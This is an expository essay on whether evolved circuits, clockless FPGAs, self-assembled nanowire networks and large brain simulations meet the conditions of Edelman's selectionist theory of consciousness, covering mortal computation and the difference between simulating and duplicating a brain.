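The manufacturer soon discontinued this type of chip, which stopped most such work for about two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a cheap modern FPGA and found that the evolved circuit depended much more on the individual chip. They evolved a circuit that pulsed at a chosen rate, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency.

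A circuit can even come to depend on its surroundings. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One circuit earned a near-perfect score but turned out to be a radio receiver.

### What clockless chips do now

Newer FPGAs can change the function of a cell in less than a microsecond, so evolution on the chip is much faster. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) evolved 100 networks of 100 cells each for 10,000 generations in several hours. The best network recognised almost 60 per cent of handwritten digits from images reduced to 32 bits. A good conventional network could recognise no more than about 87 per cent from the same reduced images. Another evolved network learned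 to repeat a sequence of bits with a delay of three steps. It had no memory cells and held the bits in the chip's capacitance and signal delays.

*Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (Oliveira Gomes and Rontani, May 2026) describes a network of 196 spiking neurons built from clockless gates on an ordinary FPGA. Each neuron counts up for excitatory spikes and down for inhibitory ones, and fires when the count reaches a threshold, four for most neurons. Each spike lasts about 2 nanoseconds.

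The chip sets the strength of a synapse through its wiring, whereas Loihi and BrainScaleS-2 store it as a number. To give a connection a weight of 2, the design splits the incoming spike between two paths, one slower than the other, so that two pulses reach the counter. A stronger synapse therefore differs physically from a weaker one, as the physical reading requires.

The network recognised spoken digits in English and German with 84.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.5 per cent for the best analog system and about 96 per cent for the best software. A random procedure set the network's connections and weights before the chip was configured, and they stayed fixed. All the learning took place in a separate computer, which was trained on labelled recordings to interpret the network's spikes. The network therefore resembles a primary repertoire on which selection never acts. Oliveira Gomes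 and Rontani suggest that switching between alternative paths could let the synapses change, but they have not built this.

### Selection with and without copying

Thompson's genetic algorithm copied successful circuits, with changes, and discarded the rest. In Edelman's theory a successful circuit stays where it is and its connections grow stronger. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, use an equation by the theorist George Price to show what the two processes have in common:

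w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the value of some trait in variant i, wᵢ is the factor by which that variant becomes more or less common, and bars mark averages. The covariance term measures how much variants with more of the trait spread at the expense of the others. The last term covers changes in the variants themselves, such as mutations.

For example, a brain might contain two circuits that are equally likely to respond to a striped block. One triggers grasping (z = 1) and the other does not (z = 0), so the average of z is 0.5. After a good taste, the first circuit's chance of responding is multiplied by 1.5 and the other's by 0.5. The average of w is 1, the covariance is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the last term is zero because neither circuit has changed what it does. Selection therefore raises the average of z to 0.75, even though nothing was copied.

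Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist in Price's sense but not Darwinian, because neuronal groups do not multiply. They use the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, which says that a unit of evolution must multiply, pass on its characteristics, and sometimes vary when it does so. Thompson's strings of bits meet all three conditions, and *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* gives binary strings in a genetic algorithm as an example of such units.

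*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* points out that neural Darwinism, as its proponents first described it, has only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution has many. One round would have been useless to Thompson, because it would have picked the circuit with the constant 5-volt output. His success depended on new variants that appeared over thousands of generations. A machine that follows Edelman's theory has to start with a repertoire large and varied enough to contain something useful. Edelman thought the brain has such a repertoire because it has an enormous number of neuronal groups, but a chip with a few hundred neurons does not have one.

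The two processes also differ in who sets the goal. Thompson's score directly rewarded circuits for distinguishing 1 kilohertz from 10, so it was an external criterion of the kind Edelman ruled out. The score didn't specify which tone should produce the high voltage, and the best circuits switched from one answer to the other during the run. A value system would have left the animal to discover that the difference between the tones mattered, and would have acted within one lifetime. Thompson's computer reset the chip before each test, and no circuit changed while it was running.

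### The five tests

| Test | Thompson's circuit | Oliveira Gomes and Rontani's network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection | Yes, for wiring and functions, but by an outside computer with a human goal | No: a random procedure set the wiring and strengths |
| 2. Physical variation | Partly: the candidates differed in their bits, but the result relied on physical details of the cells | Partly: gate delays vary physically, but most of the variety was written in |
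| 3. Parallel, continuous reentry | Parallel and continuous loops, but no separate maps | Parallel and continuous loops, but no separate maps |
| 4. Value-driven change | No | No |
| 5. No lossless copy | The bits copy exactly, but the behaviour does not | The design copies exactly, though its timing would probably differ |

Thompson's circuit does not fully satisfy any of the three readings. The organisational reading requires a value system, which the circuit lacks, and reentry, which it cannot have because it has no distinct areas to exchange signals. The physical reading has the same requirements and adds that selection must take place in the device, but a desktop computer kept the population, compared the scores and made the copies. On the material reading, an ordinary silicon chip has no special claim to consciousness.

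The circuit had few of Darwin VII's selectional features, but selection acted on a physical, continuous process, which Darwin VII lacked. The two machines show that a system can have either set of properties without the other.

### Mortal computation

In 2022, Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for learning that is lost with its hardware. As Kleiner recounts, Hinton imagined devices that differ in unknown ways in their connections and components. A system that learns to exploit these differences ends up with settings useful only on its own device. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because another computer can run the same program.

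The practical motive for Hinton's idea is to save energy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that hardware can use much less energy when it computes with its own physics instead of imitating the computation digitally. The drawback is that a network that learns to work around manufacturing differences, as in the Pong experiment, is tied to one device. *Mortal Computation* (2023) compares what such a network learns to an animal's knowledge, which is lost when the animal dies, and suggests that artificial general intelligence may need mortal computation.

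Thompson's circuit is an early example, though evolution, not learning, produced it. It was only partly mortal, because it lost only 7 per cent of its score when he moved it. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved was more fully mortal.

### Kleiner's argument from functionalism

Computational functionalism is the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes the usual consequence, that the material doing the computing is in principle irrelevant. Kleiner tries to show that the view has a very different consequence: if it is true, consciousness is a mortal computation. The argument is separate from the one he made with Ludwig about verified chips, and has five premises:

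1. For an experience such as pain, there is a computation that every system capable of the experience can carry out.
2. At least one conscious creature, such as a non-human animal, cannot run programs.
3. A program combines basic operations from a fixed set, such as a processor's instruction set, and any system that can carry out the program can carry out those operations.
4. Anyone with a modern programming language can write a program for any Turing computation, meaning any computation that a Turing machine can perform.
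5. Every immortal computation is a Turing computation.

A mouse can feel pain but cannot run programs, so pain is not a program. If it were, a mouse in pain would be carrying out that program and could therefore carry out its basic operations, which is all Kleiner requires of a system that can run programs. Since a program exists for every Turing computation, pain is not a Turing computation either, and so it cannot be an immortal computation.

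The inference from the mouse to the basic operations is doubtful. A mechanical adding machine adds, but it cannot run programs. By the same reasoning, addition could not be a program, yet computers add. The adding machine carries out a few operations in a fixed arrangement. Similarly, a mouse's brain might perform operations that a program could use, but have no way to load a new program.

Kleiner distinguishes a function from the computation that produces it, which gives him a possible reply. An adding machine and a laptop get the same sums by different computations, so no single computation is common to everything that adds. But a functionalist can then say that no single computation is common to everything in pain. If two systems share a computation only when they work the same way in detail, it is doubtful that all creatures in pain share one, and the first premise fails. If a looser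 similarity is enough, a mouse and a program may share a computation too.

The word "mortal" also presents a difficulty, because Kleiner interprets Hinton's use of it in two ways. A mortal computation could be an ordinary Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows, or one that goes beyond what a Turing machine does. Kleiner regards both interpretations as compatible with his assumption that immortal computations are Turing computations. But he also holds that every Turing computation is a program and every program is immortal, which together rule out the first interpretation. Thompson's circuit fits that interpretation well, since its behaviour depended on a property nobody had identified, but there is no evidence that a Turing machine could not reproduce it. A device can therefore be mortal in Hinton's practical sense without being mortal in the sense Kleiner's proof requires.

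Kleiner accepts that the proof, even if it succeeds, does not rule out conscious AI on ordinary computers, because immortal computations might be able to realise a mortal one. The proof also gives Edelman little support, because it shows only what follows if one accepts its first premise. Edelman would have rejected that premise, since he held that brains are not computers.

### Does selection make a system uncopyable?

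Selectionist theory does not require a system to be impossible to copy. Darwin VII learned by selection even though anyone could copy its memory. The physical reading does exclude Darwin VII, but for reasons other than copying.

A system can be uncopyable without being selectional. *Hybrid Boolean Networks as Physically Unclonable Functions* (2019) describes clockless networks on FPGAs that serve as fingerprints for the chips, which are hard to copy even though they have not adapted to anything. For a short time after it starts, such a network behaves chaotically, which amplifies tiny manufacturing differences. With the same design and starting state, different chips gave responses that differed in about 40 per cent of their bits, while repeated responses from one chip differed in about 5 per cent.

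Selection can even make a system easier to copy. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. Whitley and colleagues report that he later built such a test setup, which he called the Evolvatron. Evolution also depends on copying, since the genetic algorithm could not have improved on a good circuit without reproducing its bits accurately.

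A selected system becomes hard to copy when its parts vary physically and selection tests it on only one set of parts. Both conditions hold for an animal's brain. Its circuits differ from those of every other brain, and nothing in the animal's life would favour connection strengths that also worked in another animal's brain. Edelman's theory therefore gives a reason to expect that what a brain has learned could not be transferred intact, but it does not make this a condition of consciousness.

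## Self-assembled nanowire networks: wiring that nobody designed

Thompson's circuit relied on physical details that nobody had specified, but it ran on a regular grid of cells that engineers had laid out. A self-assembled nanowire network lacks even that grid. Researchers scatter thousands of very thin metal wires over a surface, and the wires connect wherever they happen to cross. The University of Sydney's *Nanowire neural network* (2023), a press release, compares the result to a heap of pick-up sticks.

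### How a crossing becomes a memristor

Loeffler, Diaz-Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic learning, working memory, and metaplasticity in nanowire networks*, made their networks from polymer-coated silver wires. They put a drop of ethanol containing the wires on a glass plate with two facing rows of gold electrodes, 3 millimetres apart. The ethanol evaporated and left the wires lying at random, with about three wires for every four square micrometres.

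The coating insulates the wires from each other where they cross. Applying a voltage makes silver ions drift through the coating towards the opposite wire, turn back into metal there, and build up a filament that bridges the gap (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems*). Without the voltage, the filament dissolves within milliseconds to seconds. The resistance of a crossing therefore depends on its recent history, which makes the crossing a memristor.

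A simple model shows how this produces memory. Let x stand for how complete the filament is, from 0 for no filament to 1 for a full bridge:

V = R(x)·I, where R(x) = 10 − 8x

V is in volts, R in thousands of ohms and I in thousandths of an ampere (milliamperes). We assume that current builds the filament at the rate dx/dt = 5I, and that x halves every second when no current flows. We also treat the current as constant during each pulse to keep the arithmetic short.

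A one-second pulse of 1 volt reaches a fresh crossing. The resistance is 10 kilohms, so the current is 0.1 milliamperes and x rises to 0.5. During a one-second pause, x falls to 0.25, which leaves the resistance at 8 kilohms. A second, identical pulse therefore drives 0.125 milliamperes, 25 per cent more than the first. It raises x to 0.875 and lowers the resistance to 3 kilohms. If the pause had lasted a minute, x would have fallen almost to 0, and the second pulse would have had nearly the same effect as the first.

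Researchers simulate whole networks using a model with thresholds. *Autonomous Chaotic Time Series Prediction using Physical Neuromorphic Networks* (Rajesh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the filament grows when the voltage across the crossing is above an upper threshold, decays when it is below a lower one, and stays the same in between. A crossing conducts about a thousand times better when fully on than when off.

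When one crossing begins to conduct better, the voltages across the others shift, which can push some over their thresholds and let others decay. Current between one pair of electrodes can therefore change the pathways between another pair. These pathways last longer than single filaments. In Loeffler and colleagues' type of network, they begin to fade after 35 to 90 seconds but can take hours to disappear. A large enough current can break a wire, and a new filament may then grow across the break, which permanently changes the wiring.

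### Recognising digits

Zhu, Lilak and colleagues (2023), in *Online dynamical learning and sequence memory with neuromorphic nanowire networks*, used a network of silver selenide wires on a grid of 16 electrodes. A computer turned each image of a handwritten digit into 784 voltage pulses, one per pixel, and sent them to one electrode. It recorded the voltages at five others, where the signal arrived changed in different ways by the different parts of the network it had passed through.

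The computer did the rest of the work. It aligned the recordings in time and multiplied them by 39,200 weights to get a score for each of the ten digits. After each training image, it used the correct label to adjust the weights. This approach, called reservoir computing, uses the network to transform the input and trains only an output layer. After one pass through 50,000 images, the system recognised 93.4 per cent of new digits, or 91.6 per cent with a single recording electrode.

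Zhu and colleagues also trained the output layer by a conventional method, going through the images 100 times, and reached 91.4 per cent. Both methods used recordings from the same network, so the improvement came from a better training algorithm in the computer. The university announced in a press release that a physical neural network had learned and remembered "on the fly", but this task was learned by changing weights in the computer. It is also unclear how much the network helped, because a simple output layer can recognise most handwritten digits directly from the pixels.

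The network's own memory mattered more in another task. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly sent it the digits 1, 4, 7, 5, 1, 4, 7, 9, in varying handwriting. The computer then reconstructed the image of an earlier digit from the network's conductance (how easily current flowed through it) while later digits were passing through. The computer could infer some of the earlier digits from the order of the sequence. The digits 1, 4 and 7 follow both the 5 and the 9, so they can't distinguish the two, and reconstructions of the 9 improved sharply once the computer could also use data from the next digit. But reconstructions got worse when the researchers replaced the conductance data with voltage recordings that carried no memory, so the network retained something about earlier images.

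### Training the pathways themselves

Loeffler and colleagues trained the network itself, using a task based on the n-back test of human working memory, in which a person says whether an item matches the one from n steps earlier. The network received seven patterns in turn. Each pattern activated one to three of the nine input electrodes and had its own output electrode. The network then received one of the patterns again, and passed if most of the current came out at the correct output.

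During training, a Python program measured the output currents and adjusted the output voltages:

Δ = β(y − d), and V_out becomes V_out + Δ

Here y is the current at the correct output, d is the desired current, and β sets the size of each adjustment. If too little current arrives, Δ is negative and the program lowers that output's voltage. The larger voltage difference between input and output drives more current along the paths between them, which builds up their filaments.

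With this training alone, the network passed 61 per cent of tests when the pattern was one step back and 37 per cent when it was seven steps back, compared with 14 per cent expected by chance. Loeffler and colleagues then added reinforcement. After a failed test, the program raised the target current for the correct output and lowered it for the others. Accuracy became nearly perfect however many steps back the pattern was.

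This result is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern was the target in every test. A network that always sent most of its current to that pattern's output would have scored perfectly without distinguishing between patterns. A simpler task, in which either of two patterns could be the target, gives better evidence of learning. On that task, the physical network succeeded in 44 of 50 rounds with reinforcement and 23 of 50 without it.

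The network stored what it learned in its own filaments, not in an output layer. But the program held the correct answers, calculated the errors and determined when to reinforce. The training signal was therefore feedback in the engineering sense, which Edelman and Gally distinguish from reentry.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly improved the models and widened the range of tasks. Rajesh and colleagues tested whether a network could help predict the Mackey–Glass series, a standard sequence of numbers in which small errors grow quickly. After training the output layer, they used each prediction as the next input, so the system received no more correct values. Over 100 steps its predictions were 90.4 per cent accurate, so the typical error was just under a tenth of the series' range. Accuracy was 89.7 per cent for a more chaotic version. These results required 20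 readings from each measured wire per step, and with only one, accuracy fell to 81.5 and 76.2 per cent respectively.

This study simulated a network of 500 wires and 9,905 crossings, so a conventional computer did all the computation, including the part that physical wires would do. Rajesh and colleagues note that experiments still have to show whether large physical networks would perform as well.

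Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, measured physical networks. They held one at 3.6 volts for more than four hours and found that its conductance kept fluctuating, with a sudden jump about every 12 seconds on average. They attribute the jumps to filaments forming or breaking at important crossings between nanowires. Their model of these fluctuations could help engineers use the randomness in computation.

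Most reservoir systems still depend on a slow digital stage to interpret their output, according to *Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing* (2026), which studies a related kind of self-assembled network. Caravelli and colleagues describe designs in which an array of memristors would replace this digital stage. That would remove much of the conventional computer, but someone would still have to supply the correct answers during training.

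### Variety without neuronal groups

A nanowire network comes closer than any of the earlier machines to the way variety arises in Edelman's primary repertoire. TrueNorth's variety has to come from numbers that somebody loads, and BrainScaleS-2 adds manufacturing differences to a wiring plan. A nanowire network has no list of connections, not even one produced by a random number generator. Caravelli and colleagues compare this to the fact that no two brains are identical. Many possible routes also exist between any two electrodes before training, which strengthens some of them. This fits Edelman's central idea of selection among existing variants.

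The variation may also be useful. Loeffler and colleagues ran the seven-pattern task in a simulation whose crossings all decayed at the same rate. Without reinforcement, its accuracy fell from 95 per cent for patterns one step back to below chance for those seven steps back, where the physical network's accuracy was still 37 per cent. They think the main reason is that real filaments form and decay at different rates, so some last longer than others. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the physical network was larger and the simulation reset all its crossings between trials. Still, the result contrasts with the Pong experiment on BrainScaleS-2, where reducing the differences between neurons improved performance.

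Loeffler and colleagues used two networks with different wiring, and the results varied but followed similar trends. Darwin VII's subjects likewise learned to behave alike despite having different circuits. Two networks are too few to establish degeneracy, but they suggest that the method does not depend on one particular arrangement of wires.

However, Edelman's repertoire consists of densely connected neuronal groups. Loeffler and colleagues aimed to scatter the wires evenly, so there is no reason to expect such groups in their network. A brain's variety also arises within an anatomy that genes constrain. A nanowire network has variety but no such anatomy, so it resembles a small patch of a repertoire more than a simplified brain.

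### Feedback loops are not enough for reentry

Papers on nanowire networks often call the wiring "recurrent", meaning that it contains loops. Edelman and Gally note that other researchers use the same word for reentry, but their own definition is narrower. In reentry, two localised populations of excitatory neurons stimulate each other at the same time. Individual neurons don't have to be connected in matching pairs, so random wiring would not rule out reentry.

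A loop of wires does not by itself carry signals back and forth. The standard model treats every crossing as a resistance, so current flows only from higher voltage to lower and cannot travel round a loop to where it started. Crossings do influence each other in both directions, because a change in one alters the voltage across others, and their response alters the voltage across the first. This happens in parallel and in continuous time, as the physical reading requires. But the crossings are adjusting to each other within one circuit, whereas a neuron that receives a signal can send out a new spike.

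The larger obstacle is that the network has no separate maps for reentry to coordinate, such as the visual and touch maps in Edelman's simplest example. *Memristance and transmemristance in multiterminal memristive systems* (2026) describes how researchers can divide a network into regions and treat each as a single node, but these regions may exist only in the analysis, and dividing evenly scattered wires into two regions does not make one a visual map and the other a touch map.

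Edelman and Gally also write that researchers have rarely, if ever, characterised reentry in an invertebrate. Insect brains contain many looped circuits, so Edelman and Gally evidently mean something more specific than loops. By their definition, the feedback in a random nanowire network is not reentry.

An experimenter might come closer by connecting a camera to one network and touch sensors to another, then joining the two with many connections that carry signals both ways. Loeffler and colleagues suggest that more demanding memory tasks may need several networks linked in parallel, though they aim for greater capacity rather than reentry. Any such design would reintroduce a plan, since someone would have to decide which networks to make and how to join them. Edelman's theory allows this, because he expected large-scale anatomy to constrain the variation within it.

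### Selection without value

A nanowire network can select a pathway without any training signal. Manning, Niosi and colleagues showed in *Emergence of winner-takes-all connectivity paths in random nanowire networks* (2018) that, with certain kinds of crossing, a single dominant path forms across the whole network along the lowest-energy route. *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) describes the crossings as having "learned" that this is the most efficient route.

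According to Edelman and Gally, reentrant networks in the brain also show winner-take-all behaviour, but their similarity to nanowire networks is limited. The wires settle on a path because it takes the least energy, and nothing in the network signals that one outcome matters more than another. In an animal, a value system could strengthen a less efficient circuit because it led to food.

Loeffler and colleagues use reinforcement that favours particular outcomes, but it comes from software outside the network and requires a known correct output. Caravelli and colleagues compare this kind of training to a genetic algorithm in which fitness is how closely the actual output matches the desired one. As in Thompson's experiment, variants are selected according to a human goal rather than a value system.

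The networks in these experiments also had no body. Their inputs came from image files, preset patterns or a mathematical series, and their outputs had no effect on any environment. Rajesh and colleagues' simulated system did receive its own predictions as input, but through a calculation rather than an environment. Caravelli and colleagues name robotics as a possible use for physical networks. A robot with touch or taste sensors could supply a value signal by changing the voltages across the whole network whenever something good or bad happened, without a program that contained the correct answer. It is not yet known whether the network would then form useful categories.

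### The five tests

| Test | Physical nanowire network |
|---|---|
| 1. Selection | Chance sets the wiring; stimulation strengthens some existing paths, though outside software chooses which ones in the training experiments |
| 2. Physical variation | Yes, in both the wiring and the crossings |
| 3. Parallel, continuous reentry | Parallel and continuous interaction, but no separate maps and no reentry |
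| 4. Value-driven change | Training physically changes the connections, but the network has no value system or body |
| 5. No lossless copy | Yes: nobody can read out and reproduce all the crossings |

The network is the clearest example of physical variation among the machines so far. Changes in its connections also depend less on calculation than they do in BrainScaleS-2, where a processor calculates each new strength and stores it as a number. In Loeffler and colleagues' experiment, the program calculates only the voltages at the electrodes, and the movement of silver determines what happens at each crossing.

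This is also why the learned state is hard to copy. Engineers can copy BrainScaleS-2's stored weights to another chip and retrain it briefly, but a nanowire network has no list of weights to copy. Its electrodes touch only some of the wires, and another network would have different crossings anyway. The weights in Zhu and colleagues' output layer can be copied exactly, but they fit the responses of only one network. Such networks are therefore a strong example of Hinton's mortal computation. Their individuality may not last, however, because Milano and colleagues found signs that under a constant voltage, a network's conductance settles at the same level whatever state it started in, which would gradually erase the effects of its earlier history.

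A nanowire network fails both the organisational and the physical readings because it lacks reentry and a value system. Adding wires would not change this, because a much larger random network would still have no maps to connect and nothing to signal what matters.

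## Edelman's thalamocortical model: what it would take to build it instead of simulating it

Edelman's institute published a model with both the separate maps and the value system that nanowire networks lack, but only as software. *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) simulates the cortex together with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Izhikevich and Edelman started with this system because human consciousness depends on it, and they hoped such models could eventually be used to test ideas about how consciousness arises.

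### A million neurons on sixty processors

The model took its long-distance fibres between brain areas from scans of human brains, including Izhikevich's own. The local wiring of the six cortical layers came from reconstructions of cat visual cortex, and the firing patterns came from recordings in rats. Most runs had a million neurons of 22 basic types and almost half a billion synapses. Each neuron had a cell body and several dendritic compartments, which are sections of its branching input fibres, so the model had tens of millions of compartments.

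Every neuron and every compartment followed the same two equations:

C dv/dt = k(v − v_r)(v − v_t) − u + I

du/dt = a[b(v − v_r) − u]

Here v is the membrane potential, v_r is its resting value, v_t is a threshold, C is the capacitance, k is a scaling constant, and I is the current from synapses and dendrites. Between v_r and v_t the product of the two brackets is negative, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. Above v_t the product is positive and drives the voltage up faster and faster. For example, suppose C is 100 picofarads, k is 0.7, v_r is −60 millivolts, v_t is −40 millivolts, and u and I are zero. A neuron at −50 millivolts then loses 0.7 millivolts per millisecond, and one at −30 millivolts gains 2.1.

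The recovery variable u stands for the net effect of the membrane's voltage-dependent currents. The constant b sets how strongly u follows the voltage, and a sets how quickly. When v reaches a peak of about 50 millivolts, the neuron spikes. The program then resets v and adds a fixed amount to u, which usually makes the next spike harder to produce.

Long-term learning depended on the timing of spikes and on simulated dopamine, which acted as a value signal. As on Loihi, each synapse had a tag e that depended on the recent firing of the two neurons it joined. The tag faded with time, and the strength s of the synapse changed at a rate that depended on the dopamine level D:

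ds/dt = e·D

If the tag fades with a time constant of one second, 37% of it remains after a second, so a delayed reward can still strengthen the connections that led to it. Learning did not change the model's inhibitory synapses.

The simulation ran on a cluster of 60 processors, which took about a minute to compute one second of activity. At first the network stopped firing within seconds, however many spikes Izhikevich and Edelman used to start it. They added random background signals at every synapse for 30 minutes of model time while learning continued. When they removed these signals, the network stayed active without input, because learning had adjusted its connections so that patterns of spikes could keep circulating. Activity sustained itself only in networks of more than 10,000 neurons.

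Several features of real brain activity appeared without anyone building them in. The network as a whole produced slow rhythms of 1 to 3 cycles a second, typical of sleep, and others of about 10 cycles a second, typical of an idle human cortex. Areas that correspond to movement and touch had a strong rhythm of about 20 cycles a second. The local wiring was the same everywhere, so this difference must have come largely from the long-distance connections. Waves of activity up to a centimetre across travelled over the cortex at about 0.1 metres per second. Over minutes, activity alternated between groups of regions, as it does in people at rest.

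The model was also so sensitive that one extra spike in one neuron changed the activity of the entire network within half a second. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a review, lists this as a shortcoming. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure whether it meant that only the statistics of the firing matter or that every spike helps to determine the state of the brain. Physical neurons could not match such a sensitive simulation spike for spike for long, so anyone building the model could hope to match only its statistics.

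The model had the reentrant connections and value signal that Edelman's theory requires, but it had no body, and the published experiments did not reward it for doing anything. It also left out most of development, the process that produces the primary repertoire, so software had to supply the initial wiring. As in Darwin VII, every voltage, connection strength and dopamine level was stored as a number in computer memory.

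### A forest fire on a laptop and on a chessboard

In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz (2026) uses the 2008 model to work out what would count as building a brain and not just simulating one. Brinz starts with John Searle's idea of a machine with causal powers equivalent to a brain's. Sharing all of a brain's causal powers would mean copying its memories and emotions too, so Brinz requires only the powers relevant to what one wants to explain, which scientists already identify when they build models.

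On his account, a scientific model consists of some mathematics and an interpretation. The interpretation links each variable to a measurable property and specifies the causal processes that change the variables. A simulation only has to share the mathematical structure, while a duplicate must also have those properties and processes.

Brinz illustrates this with a model of a forest fire. Each cell in a grid holds 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree or 2 for a burning tree. At each step, trees next to a burning tree catch fire and burning trees become empty ground. A laptop can represent each cell with two capacitors, whose charges change as the model prescribes. This is a simulation, because nothing in the laptop is burning.

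Suppose students put candles on a chessboard, then light and remove them according to the same rules. The candles have the right properties, since they really are unburned or burning, but it is the students who spread the fire. If the students instead use matches, placed so that each burning match lights its neighbours, heat spreads the fire as it does in a forest. The matches therefore duplicate a forest fire with respect to this model.

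Applied to the 2008 model, this account gives six conditions for a brain duplicate:

1. It has vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons, such as capacitance, potential and current, and vast numbers with those of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes.
3. The movement of ions drives its dynamics.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change over both short and long periods.
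6. The parts have appropriate connections.

Brinz thinks that existing devices separately meet every condition except perhaps the last, but that no single device comes close to meeting them all. A silicon neuron from 1991 spikes much like a cortical cell, and an organic device from 2020 forms a synapse with living cells that release dopamine. SpiNNaker2, his example of a machine with huge numbers of neurons, is a poor choice because its neurons are programs and so have no capacitance or potential of their own.

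The third condition is also open to doubt. Izhikevich and Edelman chose equations that reproduce firing patterns without reproducing ionic currents, and Brinz acknowledges that they avoided naming specific causal processes. He includes ions because the equations simplify the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes them. If he didn't, an analog circuit with a real capacitance, voltage and current could satisfy the neuron equations as they stand. Dopamine is harder to leave out, because its concentration is one of the model's variables.

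Brinz accepts that something can be a duplicate only relative to a model. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a heart's pumping, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its tissue but cannot pump. Similarly, a duplicate of the 2008 model would share with the brain only what the model includes, so it could meet all six conditions and still lack something that consciousness needs.

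### Duplicating only the computation

Brinz also considers the less demanding goal of duplicating the brain's computations without its biology. The same computation can run in different media. For example, a logic gate can use either voltages or magnetisation. Any measurable property can therefore represent a variable if it rises and falls in proportion to that variable. The parts must also interact in the arrangement that the computation specifies.

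He applies this to artificial neural networks, in which the activation of neuron j is

a_j = φ(Σ xᵢw_ji)

Here xᵢ is the activation of input neuron i, w_ji is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and φ is a function that converts the total into an activation. A classroom device made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys duplicates a tiny network of this kind. Its lever displacements represent the activations, and its pulley positions represent the weights.

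A digital chip fails the test of proportion because of how it stores numbers. In eight-bit binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000. When a weight rises from 127 to 128, all eight memory cells switch, although the weight has grown by less than 1 per cent. An ordinary computer also has the wrong arrangement of parts, because the memory cells that represent two connected neurons interact no more directly than those that represent two unconnected ones.

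In an analog circuit with memristors, voltages can represent the activations and conductances the weights. The current through each memristor is then the product of the two, and currents that meet on one wire add up. For example, 0.2 volts across 10 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 30 microsiemens give 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. Doubling a weight means doubling a conductance. Brinz concludes that such circuits are candidates for duplicating small, simple neural computations. BrainScaleS-2 is a borderline case because its membrane voltages scale with the values they represent, but its weights are six-bit numbers that become proportional currents only when a spike arrives.

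However, the test depends on how a chip encodes numbers, not only on whether it is analog. A digital chip could store a weight of 5 by charging five capacitors and a weight of 10 by charging ten. Its total charge would then be proportional to the weight, except that it would change in small steps, and Brinz allows a margin of error. It would be surprising if such a minor change in encoding turned a simulation into a duplicate.

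*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* also considers the objection that a digital computer might have the right properties at a higher level. A gas has a temperature even though no single molecule in it does. In the same way, a group of capacitors might have the property of representing 0.93, and this property would change exactly as the model requires. Brinz replies that the order of temperatures does not depend on convention, since hotter things have more energetic molecules whichever scale we use. A pattern of charges represents 0.93 only under a particular coding scheme, and could represent a larger or smaller number under another.

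This reply works better against a file of stored numbers than against a running chip. On Loihi, the circuits determine the effect of each stored pattern. A weight of 100 moves the receiving neuron twice as far towards its threshold as a weight of 50, and an experimenter could confirm this by counting how many input spikes the neuron needs before it fires. That count does not depend on how anyone interprets the memory. Brinz could answer that the count measures the behaviour of a whole core, while the test requires a property of the part that represents the synapse. But then he would need to explain why the property must belong to that part alone.

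Another objection comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's view that virtual objects really exist. If he is right, a brain simulation contains virtual neurons with virtual voltages, which might make it a virtual duplicate of the brain. Brinz points out that even Chalmers does not think a virtual voltage is a voltage, so the simulation still could not duplicate the brain's biology. On whether it could duplicate the brain's computations, Brinz replies that it is disputed whether virtual events can cause anything. He adds that a computer's calculations do not determine which virtual objects exist, since the program for a forest fire could equally well represent the spread of a disease.

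The second reply is weak here, because a duplicate of a computation needs only some property that changes in the right way. It does not matter whether the virtual objects are trees or patients. The dispute about virtual causes is more relevant, because the parts of a duplicate have to affect each other.

### Cortical circuits that have run

Most tests of neuromorphic hardware on cortical circuits use a smaller model that Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It has less than a tenth as many neurons as the 2008 model but more than half as many synapses, because Izhikevich and Edelman had to reduce the number of synapses per neuron to make their simulation manageable. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares how fast different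 machines run the Potjans–Diesmann model. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) describes a reduced version running on BrainScaleS-1, the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2.

| System | Speed compared with a real brain | Size of circuit |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | 20 times slower | Full |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | Equal | Full |
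| IBM INC-3000, a cluster of reconfigurable chips, 2022 | 4 times faster | Full |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips, 2023 | 20 times faster | Full |
| One consumer graphics card, 2023 | Almost 4 times faster | Full |
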